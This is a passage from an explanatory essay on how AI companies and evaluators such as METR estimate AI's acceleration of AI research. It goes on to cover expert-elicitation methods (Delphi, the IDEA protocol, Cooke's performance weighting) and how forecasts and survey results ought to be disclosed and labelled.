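The index measures who does the work, not how long it takes, so the figure doesn't show whether AI saves time. In the 2025 trial, the tasks that involved AI took longer than those that didn't. Bloomberg's report by Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, nevertheless called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

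### How Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace

In July, Anthropic had concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 5, was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and didn't cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. This is compatible with the index. If parts of a job take up shares *w*ᵢ of the original working time, and AI makes each part *s*ᵢ times as fast, the whole job becomes

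1 / Σ(*w*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, the whole would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35 times, as fast.

AI probably speeds up some of the collaborative work too. In the table, the index's shares count as shares of working time: 26% led by AI, 64% collaborative, and 10% with less AI or none.

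| AI-led work | Collaborative work | All work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| 5 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast |
| 5 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 2.1 times as fast |

The index would be 26% in every row, so it can't tell us whether the pace of work has doubled.

Faster work doesn't speed up progress by the same factor either, because researchers still have to wait for training runs and someone has to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If half of a project's duration is waiting that AI can't shorten, doing the other half 2.1 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast.

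METR, however, doubts that the acceleration was still small. On 5 November, it published two reports based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that much of the increase came from using AI. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

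METR's twofold figure has the advantage of starting from benchmark scores over time instead of opinions about how helpful AI is. Deciding how much of the change is due to AI still takes judgement, and METR's researchers disagreed. They also warned that progress might not have doubled on messier tasks, which are harder to grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up.

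### Ratings and thresholds

When a company's decision depends on a rating threshold, an error of a few points near that threshold can change what the company does, while the same error in a published survey misinforms some readers. Anthropic, for example, could treat the risk as low because it judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. It had also committed to more comprehensive risk reports if it became less confident of this.

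If people overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as the developers did in 2025, a threshold based on their answers would probably be crossed too early, which would be the safer mistake. But a company that knows about the 2025 trial can use it to discount a high answer. The developers believed they were 1.25 times as fast but were 0.84 times as fast, so their belief was too high by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the Mythos poll's figure of four by 1.5 gives 2.7, which would still be a very large gain. Nothing suggests that the error is the same for other people with much better tools, so the trial is no basis for choosing 2.7 over four, or for dismissing both.

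The company's choice of question also matters. Anthropic's survey was about replacing a researcher. METR points out that AI might accelerate progress enormously without replacing everyone, if it ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction. Respondents could then correctly say that the threshold hadn't been met, even though the danger it was meant to warn of had arrived.

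The companies have good reasons for using such evidence. Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do research had become too easy to rule anything out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. A trial inside a company would require some of its researchers to work without AI, and METR has found it hard to get even paid volunteers to do that. METR considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence because they are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies. It recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more soberly than the employees who use the tools.

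Outside evaluators could check the companies' ratings. Anthropic plans to have several organisations work inside the company and verify figures such as the index. METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows one difficulty with this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, although it's "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

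## Safeguards: elicitation, disclosure and labelling

After surveying 16 staff, Anthropic followed up only with the five who had given worrying answers. Organisers can avoid the bias this creates by giving every respondent a second chance to answer.

### Asking twice

In a Delphi study, experts answer privately, see the group's answers and reasons without names attached, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known professor to sway the others, and the reasons can reveal that two people understood a question differently.

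Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks but gave detailed ratings only for those they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They also used five-point scales to rate who is vulnerable to the risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Assuming governments and companies take no extra precautions, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

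Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the group's answers, one another's comments, and summaries written by an AI model. The form already contained their earlier answers, which saves time but makes it easiest to leave an answer unchanged.

Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Losing the other 58 can shift the average in a way that looks like a change of opinion. If the 214 had always put some risk at 12% and the 58 had put it at 4%, the average would rise from 10.3% in the first round to 12% in the last. Comparing only the people who answered in both rounds avoids this.

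Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how far they moved between rounds, which could be calculated from the public data. The reported drop in average severity, 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, is the difference between a scenario without extra precautions and one with them, not a change between rounds. Even a large change between rounds wouldn't show that the answers had improved, because people may change an answer after reading a good argument or just because they see from the histogram that they are far from everyone else. Discussion sometimes changes answers very little, as in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

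The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation to the Delphi method. Each expert makes a private estimate, discusses the question with the group, and then makes a second private estimate. The discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up ambiguous wording, and the experts don't have to agree. Such a discussion would probably have caught the confusion over LEAP's scenario question. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes the protocol's use with cybersecurity experts. They saw the hardest task that a hypothetical language model could solve on the Cybench benchmark, and estimated the chance that a criminal group with access to the model would succeed in developing and deploying malware.

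For each quantity, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. An expert might give a range of 10% to 40%, a best guess of 20%, and a confidence of 60%. An analyst who wants a 90% range from everyone can then multiply the distance from this expert's best guess to each end of the range by 1.5 (90/60), which gives 5% to 50%. Letting people set their own confidence is meant to reduce the kind of overconfidence Carlini found when he asked directly for 90% ranges.

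These safeguards take a lot of expert time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) needed 50 best guesses from each expert, with ranges and reasons, for a single model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. At ten minutes each, that would take more than eight hours before the second round. To save time, the researchers stopped asking about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. An organiser can't hold these discussions with 2,778 respondents, so the choice is often between a large sample of quick answers and a small sample of careful ones.

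### Weighting experts by test questions

Giving every expert an equal say is simple, but some judge their own uncertainty much better than others. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues in the 1980s, tests them on this first. Alongside the real questions, experts answer *calibration questions* from their own field, whose answers they don't know but the organisers do or soon will. For example, a panel on food-borne illness estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200, and the average of the 48 experts' middle estimates was 533.

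For each calibration question, an expert typically gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, in the long run 5% of the true answers will be below her lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% above her highest value. With *N* questions, the analyst compares the observed shares *s*ᵢ with these expected shares *p*ᵢ by calculating

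2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

The analyst uses a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom to convert this number into the expert's accuracy score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score, for informativeness, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the analyst can set a minimum accuracy score below which the weight is zero.

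Here are three invented experts with ten calibration questions each. The informativeness scores are invented too, but the accuracy scores follow from the formula.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bands, from lowest to highest | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Informativeness | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.0002 |
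| **Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05** | 73% | 27% | 0% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, and seven of the ten true answers fell outside them. Suppose A now gives an event a 30% chance, B gives it 60% and C gives it 95%. The panel's probability is 62% with equal weights and 38% with the weights in the table.

The accuracy score dominates because it varies much more than informativeness. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 studies and found that the best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), also covering 33 studies, reports that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate.

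### Does the weighting work?

Researchers rarely learn the answers to the real questions in these studies, so they test performance weighting by holding back some of the calibration questions. With ten questions, they set the weights using eight, test the weighted panel on the other two, and repeat for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found that weighting by performance beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in five million times.

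The advantage of weighting comes from narrower ranges, though, and calibration is slightly worse. On the held-back questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 for the weighted panels and 0.54 for the equally weighted ones. Colson and Cooke found that weighting roughly doubled informativeness, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide.

For a single best estimate, most of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions with equal weights, which is easier than also weighting experts by performance. Cooke and colleagues report that averaging the experts' middle values gave errors 1.65 times as large as the full method with performance weights. They call this a 65% reduction in error, but going from 1.65 to 1 is a reduction of 39%. Averaging middle values also gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining full distributions with equal weights. Dividing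 1.65 by 1.46 gives errors about 1.13 times as large for equal weights as for performance weights, so performance weights added relatively little once the experts had supplied ranges.

Critics have objected that early tests scored the model with its own formula. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 earlier studies, but that the researchers had used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Testing the weights on separate questions removes that problem, but the main comparison still multiplies accuracy by informativeness, as the weights do. Given the scores of 0.43 and 0.54, someone who cares mostly about accuracy could prefer equal weights.

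Ten test questions may also be too few to separate good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that chance couldn't reproduce the differences between the real experts. So the differences are mostly real, even if ten questions measure any one person's skill poorly.

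### Finding test questions about AI

A good calibration question resembles the actual forecasting question. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) asked experts to forecast changes in food prices and tested them on past changes. Experts forecasting when AGI will arrive can't be tested this way, because there are no past arrivals to ask about. Published benchmark scores are a poor substitute, because the experts may remember them.

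An organiser could instead ask about unpublished results, such as how many of 500 private tasks a new model solved. Weighting respondents by their accuracy on these questions would be reasonable for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores. It would be much harder to justify for AGI dates, because accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no relationship to beliefs about the long run.

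The outcomes of AI questions also tend to be correlated, as the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were. An expert may get all ten questions wrong for the same reason, and the formula would treat this as ten separate failures. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for related questions, but it can't make up for the lack of independent ones.

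Organisers also can't choose forecasters on credentials alone. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, list five kinds of evidence of forecasting skill, in rough order from strongest to weakest: past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour on the platform, psychological tests, and expertise, which includes education, publications and knowledge tests.

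### Errors that everyone shares

Private second answers and performance weights both work on differences between experts. If everyone is wrong in the same direction, there may be no difference to work on. Suppose *n* experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is *ρ*. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent experts. With 272 experts and a correlation of just 0.1, that is fewer than ten people. Inviting 2,720 experts instead would still leave it just under ten. A Delphi study may even raise the correlation, because all the experts read the same comments and summaries before answering again.

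The same doubt applies to agreement between different methods. Sarma and colleagues write that the shift to earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because it appears across several independent methods, including surveys, prediction markets and computer models. But survey respondents, traders and modellers all read the same news about AI, and many have seen the same METR chart. Their agreement is still some evidence, but it is weaker than it would be if each group had worked from different information.

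If a question never resolves, there is no outcome to reveal an error that the forecasters share. Organisers can still grade forecasters by how close they are to the group, and Atanasov and Himmelstein describe several formulas for doing so. These grades can help to identify skilled people when the group is roughly right. But if the whole group's forecasts are 30 years too late, the best grades will go to people whose forecasts are also about 30 years too late.

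### What a survey should disclose

Readers can't correct for a survey's weaknesses unless they know how the organisers ran it. The American Association for Public Opinion Research expects researchers to disclose who paid for and conducted a survey, the exact questions, the population, how they found and recruited respondents, the dates, the number of respondents, and any weighting. It also asks for the counts needed to calculate a response rate.

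Saeri and colleagues disclose most of this. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, they say, had no influence on the data or the analysis. The researchers invited 826 people who were in their own database or whom colleagues had recommended, and 20% completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks, so the panel as a whole has no response rate. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than other experts.

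The study gives three different versions of its consensus rule. The methods section counts a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers are within one point of the median and more than 60% are exactly on it. The supplement gives the second figure as more than 50%, and a caption gives only the 90% condition. On the vulnerability scale, 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3.

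How impressive this result is depends on the rule. If the rule has two conditions, some of the difference between 81% and 14% could come from the definition. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the 50% condition is met almost automatically. When the median is 3, far fewer than half of the answers can be 3. If the rule has only the 90% condition, the middle of the scale has the advantage, because answers of 2, 3 and 4 all count, so the strong agreement at the top is real.

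Besides the items on the association's list, organisers of AI surveys should publish the order of the questions, the answer options, the rule for combining answers, and whether anyone changed an answer after a follow-up. If they randomly assigned different wordings, they should report the results for each wording separately. Publishing all this costs little. The main difficulty is privacy, because even an anonymous answer may identify its author on a panel of 16 colleagues. Companies may also consider the details commercially sensitive.

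### Labels, ranges and words for uncertainty

A headline can present even a well-documented judgement as fact. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website for the Delphi study, has the headline "18 of 24 AI risk domains carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes" and attributes this to expert judgement only in the next sentence. A better headline would be "On average, experts put the probability of catastrophic outcomes at 10% or more for 18 of 24 AI risk domains".

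The 18 numbers can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they never asked for the probability of at least one catastrophe. The count of 18 is also uncertain. For false information, the average was 12.8%, with a confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a different sample of experts could easily have put it below the threshold.

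Trackers can prevent some misunderstandings by putting judgements and measurements in separate tables. Figures that mix the two, such as METR's time horizon, could go with the measurements if a note explains which inputs people estimated. Dates calculated by a model need a sensitivity table, and forecasts need a link to the forecasters' track record if they have one. But separate tables make it harder to see everything at a glance, which is the main reason to have a dashboard.

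Printing the range before the median also helps, because many readers stop at the first number. The range must be labelled as either the spread between people or the uncertainty in the group's average curve. Averaging the ends of people's ranges is a mistake. If one expert expects AGI between 2028 and 2032 and another between 2060 and 2064, the averaged range is 2044 to 2048, which both consider unlikely. In charts, even the line for a single survey needs a gap wherever the wording, respondents or method changed.

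The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which a single forecast date does not. *Likelihood* is the probability of an outcome, and the panel gives its terms fixed meanings, such as 90–100% for "very likely". *Confidence* describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". A forecast of AGI might read "50% by 2047, low confidence", where "low confidence" means that better evidence could change the forecast a great deal.

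Readers don't always interpret words such as "likely" as intended. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and found that they took the probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numbers appeared next to the words. AI forecasts usually start as numbers, so there is little reason to replace them with words.

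### One median as a data entry

A dashboard would typically show the main result of the 2023 AI Impacts survey as "Human-level AI: 2047". A complete entry could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of number | Expert judgement, from a survey |
| Event | High-level machine intelligence: "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" |
| Conditions | Feasibility, not adoption; no major disruption to science |
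| Range of the average curve | 20% by 2031, 80% by 2110 (Adamczewski's reanalysis) |
| Year at which the average curve reaches 50% | 2047 |
| The same, by version of the question | 2040 when people supplied the years, 2057 when they supplied the probabilities |
| Closely related question | 2116 for the automation of every occupation |
| Disagreement | For a 20-year horizon, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75% |
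| Method | One gamma curve per person, then the average, with both versions weighted equally |
| People invited | Authors with recent work at five AI conferences or in one journal |
| Response | 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses (15%); 1,714 answered this question |
| Date of survey | October 2023 |
| Organiser and funding | AI Impacts, which has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism; $50 for each respondent |
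| Other rounds, same definition | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2042 (2024) |
| Track record | None for this event; the survey has no procedure for settling the question |
| Confidence | Low |

Few readers will want all 16 rows, so the dashboard can put most of them behind a link. If there is room for only one line, it could be "AI researchers, 2023: 2040 or 2057 for every task, depending on how the survey asked; 2116 for every occupation". Someone has to compile the full entry once per survey and add a line when the next round appears. The confidence row takes the most thought because it is a judgement by whoever runs the dashboard, and that person should sign it.
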